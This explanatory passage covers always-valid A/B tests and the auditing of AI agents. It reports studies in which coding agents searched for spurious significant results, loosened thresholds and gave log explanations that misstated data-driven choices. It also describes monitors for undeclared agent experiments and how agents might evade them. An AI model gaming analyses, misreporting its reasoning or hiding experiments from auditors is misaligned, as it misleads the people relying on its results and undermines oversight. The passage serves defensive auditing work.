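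An always-valid test keeps its error rate however often anyone looks. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, define an always-valid p-value by the condition

P(p_T ≤ s) ≤ s for every s between 0 and 1, when there is no effect,

where T is the moment the experimenter stops, for whatever reason the data suggest. One way to build such a test is to compare how well the data fit a range of possible effects with how well they fit no effect:

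Λ = average over θ of [ p(data | θ) / p(data | no effect) ].

The designer chooses the range of effects θ beforehand. The result is significant when Λ reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% false-positive rate. If there is no effect, Λ behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and makes only fair bets. The gambler's average wealth stays at £1, so the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how long the gambler plays.

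The price is a higher bar for evidence. For a normally distributed measure, with the possible effects spread in a bell curve around zero,

Λ = (1 + k)^(−1/2) · exp( z² · k / (2(1 + k)) ),

where z is the observed difference in standard errors, and k is the squared ratio of the typical expected effect to the standard error. When k is 9, the difference has to reach 3.04 standard errors, compared with 1.96 for a single planned test. In return, the experimenter can stop early when the effect is large. Operators can also buy such tests ready-made. A commercial platform launched the method of Johari and colleagues in January 2015, and Adobe offers a related one, which Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues (2023) describe in *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform*.

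Early stopping also exaggerates the size of an effect, because tests tend to stop when chance has made the effect look larger. In simulations of a trial in *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, the true effect was 0.35, but the runs that found a significant effect estimated it at 0.53 on average. These runs used a corrected threshold, which controls false positives but doesn't remove this bias.

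These precautions apply to claims of success. A rule that stops a test to protect customers can still act on weaker evidence.

Always-valid tests don't correct for searching across measures. If the agent tries 20 measures, it should use a threshold of 0.05/20, or 0.25%, for each, which keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. The auditor can check this only if the record includes every measure the agent tried. If the agent dropped unfavourable days from the data, no threshold can correct for that.

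### When the agent does the searching

Agents will search for a significant result under mild pressure. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four agents data from an invented employment programme with 2,000 participants. The programme had no effect on any of its nine outcomes, each measured twice. The researchers asked for one "compelling, defensible finding" and told the agents to explain their choice. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5.5 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol 88% and GPT-6-Luna 98%.

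If the 18 measurements were independent, someone who tested each once would find at least one significant result 60% of the time. The agents with the highest rates therefore probably also searched through subgroups and different ways of doing the calculation. Some agents corrected their results for multiple tests, but this didn't solve the problem, because their choice of which tests to count also depended on the data.

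An auditor can measure this kind of selection, because an agent, unlike a human analyst, can be reset and run again. Gunsilius and colleagues take the analysis that the agent chose and run it on many random subsets of the data. They then give each subset to a fresh copy of the agent and see whether it chooses the same analysis. Let p be the original p-value. Let a₁ be how often the copies choose the analysis on subsets where its p-value is at most p, and a₀ how often they choose it on the other subsets. The corrected p-value is

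p · a₁ / ( p · a₁ + (1 − p) · a₀ ).

If the result doesn't affect the choice of analysis, a₁ equals a₀ and the p-value doesn't change. In one example, GPT-6-Luna analysed real survey data on immigration and support for welfare and reported a p-value of 0.0123. Copies of the model chose the same analysis on 79 of 500 favourable subsets but only 32 of 500 others. The corrected p-value is 0.030, which is about 2.4 times the reported value but still significant.

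On the invented programme, the correction reduced GPT-6-Luna's false positives from 98% to 5.1%, but it took 640 reruns for each analysis. When the programme did raise employment by 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test detected an effect in only 49.5% of datasets, compared with 78.8% for a test chosen in advance. Writing the plan first therefore avoids the reruns and detects more real effects, so rerunning the agent is best kept for analyses that had no plan.

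Other evidence suggests that agents don't always search this way. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), researchers told Claude Code and Codex to pick the defensible analysis that best supported a hypothesis. The share of estimates that significantly supported it rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for Claude Code and from 23.4% to 24.7% for Codex, but both changes were within the margin of error. Claude Code's written verdicts did change. In one run, it loosened the significance threshold to include a p-value of 0.10. An auditor should therefore check the numbers and also compare the agent's conclusion with the decision rule.

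The same model can also behave differently across tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reported false effects on most of the invented datasets but showed almost no selection on data about minimum wages, where it explicitly declined to lead with the smallest p-value. Passing one audit is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will behave on its next task.

### Looking for experiments that nobody declared

To find experiments that the agent hasn't declared, the auditor has to search the activity logs for behaviour that makes more sense as an experiment than as work. The signs below are inferred from the theory of the value of information, not from a trial, so an operator should try them on known cases before relying on them.

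An agent that gives up reward for no benefit except information may be experimenting. The auditor can estimate how much better the best available action would have been, given what the agent knew, and then ask how the result of the agent's actual choice could have helped with the approved task. For example, once a checkout works again, an agent that sends failing test orders can learn when the alarm goes off, but nothing more about the fault. A series of wasteful actions that all bear on the same unapproved question is much harder to explain as a mistake than a single one.

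This check misses experiments that the agent can run without giving anything up, such as varying the wording of a message. To find them, the auditor can look for similar situations that the agent handled differently. A language model's answers vary by chance, so the auditor first needs to know how much variation is normal. Suppose copies of the agent with no memory of earlier customers use a gentle tone 95% of the time when apologising for a late order. The live agent, however, used a gentle tone with half of its customers and a brisk one with the rest. If it later used only the tone that led to more sales, it varied its behaviour, compared the results and acted on them, as an experimenter would.

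Repeated small variations are another sign. An agent that makes 3% of its test orders fail, then 4%, then 5%, while keeping everything else the same, may be looking for a threshold. An agent tuning a setting does the same thing, so the auditor has to check whether the approved question gives the agent a reason to vary that quantity.

An experiment may not be visible in any single session. If an agent tries one wording per conversation, each conversation looks normal, and the experiment appears only when someone compares hundreds of them. The auditor should therefore search across sessions and copies of the agent, which requires identifiers and logs that last long enough to link them.

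As with other monitors, most of the search's alarms will be false if undeclared experiments are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 sessions contain one, and the search flags 80% of those but also 2% of the others. It will flag 8 real cases and about 200 innocent ones, so only about 4% of its alarms will be real. The auditor can then apply the test of intent to a copy of the agent from each flagged session, giving it the answer in advance to see whether it still takes the same actions. If this second check keeps 90% of the real cases and 5% of the innocent ones, and its errors are independent of the first, about 7 real cases and 10 innocent ones will remain. A person can read those 17 sessions carefully, but the two checks will have missed about 3 of the 10 real cases.

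These error rates are invented, and an operator has to measure the real ones. One way is by instructing some agents to run undeclared experiments on a copy of the system and mixing their logs with ordinary ones. If the search finds 40 of 50 planted experiments, its true detection rate for such cases is probably between 67% and 89%. The rate may be lower for an agent that experiments without being told to, particularly if it is trying to avoid notice.

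### Why the agent's own account is not enough

An auditor can ask the agent why it did something, or read the reasoning it wrote at the time. Both are useful, but both are outputs of the system being audited. The agent may have given an explanation because similar ones earned approval in training, and the explanation may leave out things that influenced the choice. The auditor also may not see all the reasoning, since GPT models, as Gunsilius and colleagues note, return only summaries of it.

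In the immigration study, for example, GPT-6-Luna started with one measure of support for welfare and then tested the others, which it described in its log as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". Later in the same log, it chose its final measure because that one had "the clearest negative estimate", and the reruns confirmed that the results had affected its choice. The earlier remark may have been accurate when the agent wrote it, but an auditor who stopped reading there would have wrongly concluded that the results played no part in the choice.

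In the rerun method, each copy of the agent describes its own analysis and judges whether it matches the original, and the mathematics assumes that these reports are accurate. Gunsilius and colleagues had a stronger model check the matches in their study of minimum wages. An auditor should do the same, or have a person compare the code.

An admission is usually better evidence than a denial. Take the 17 sessions that remained after both checks, of which 42% were real. Suppose agents, when asked, deny experimenting in 90% of the real cases and 99% of the innocent ones. A denial then lowers the probability that a session is real only from 42% to 40%, while an admission raises it to 88%.

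If a trainer penalises an agent whenever its written reasoning mentions an undeclared experiment, the agent may learn to stop mentioning such experiments while still running them. Auditors would then lose those admissions as evidence. It is safer to keep the agent's explanations out of the reward and to base penalties on actions that auditors can confirm in the logs.
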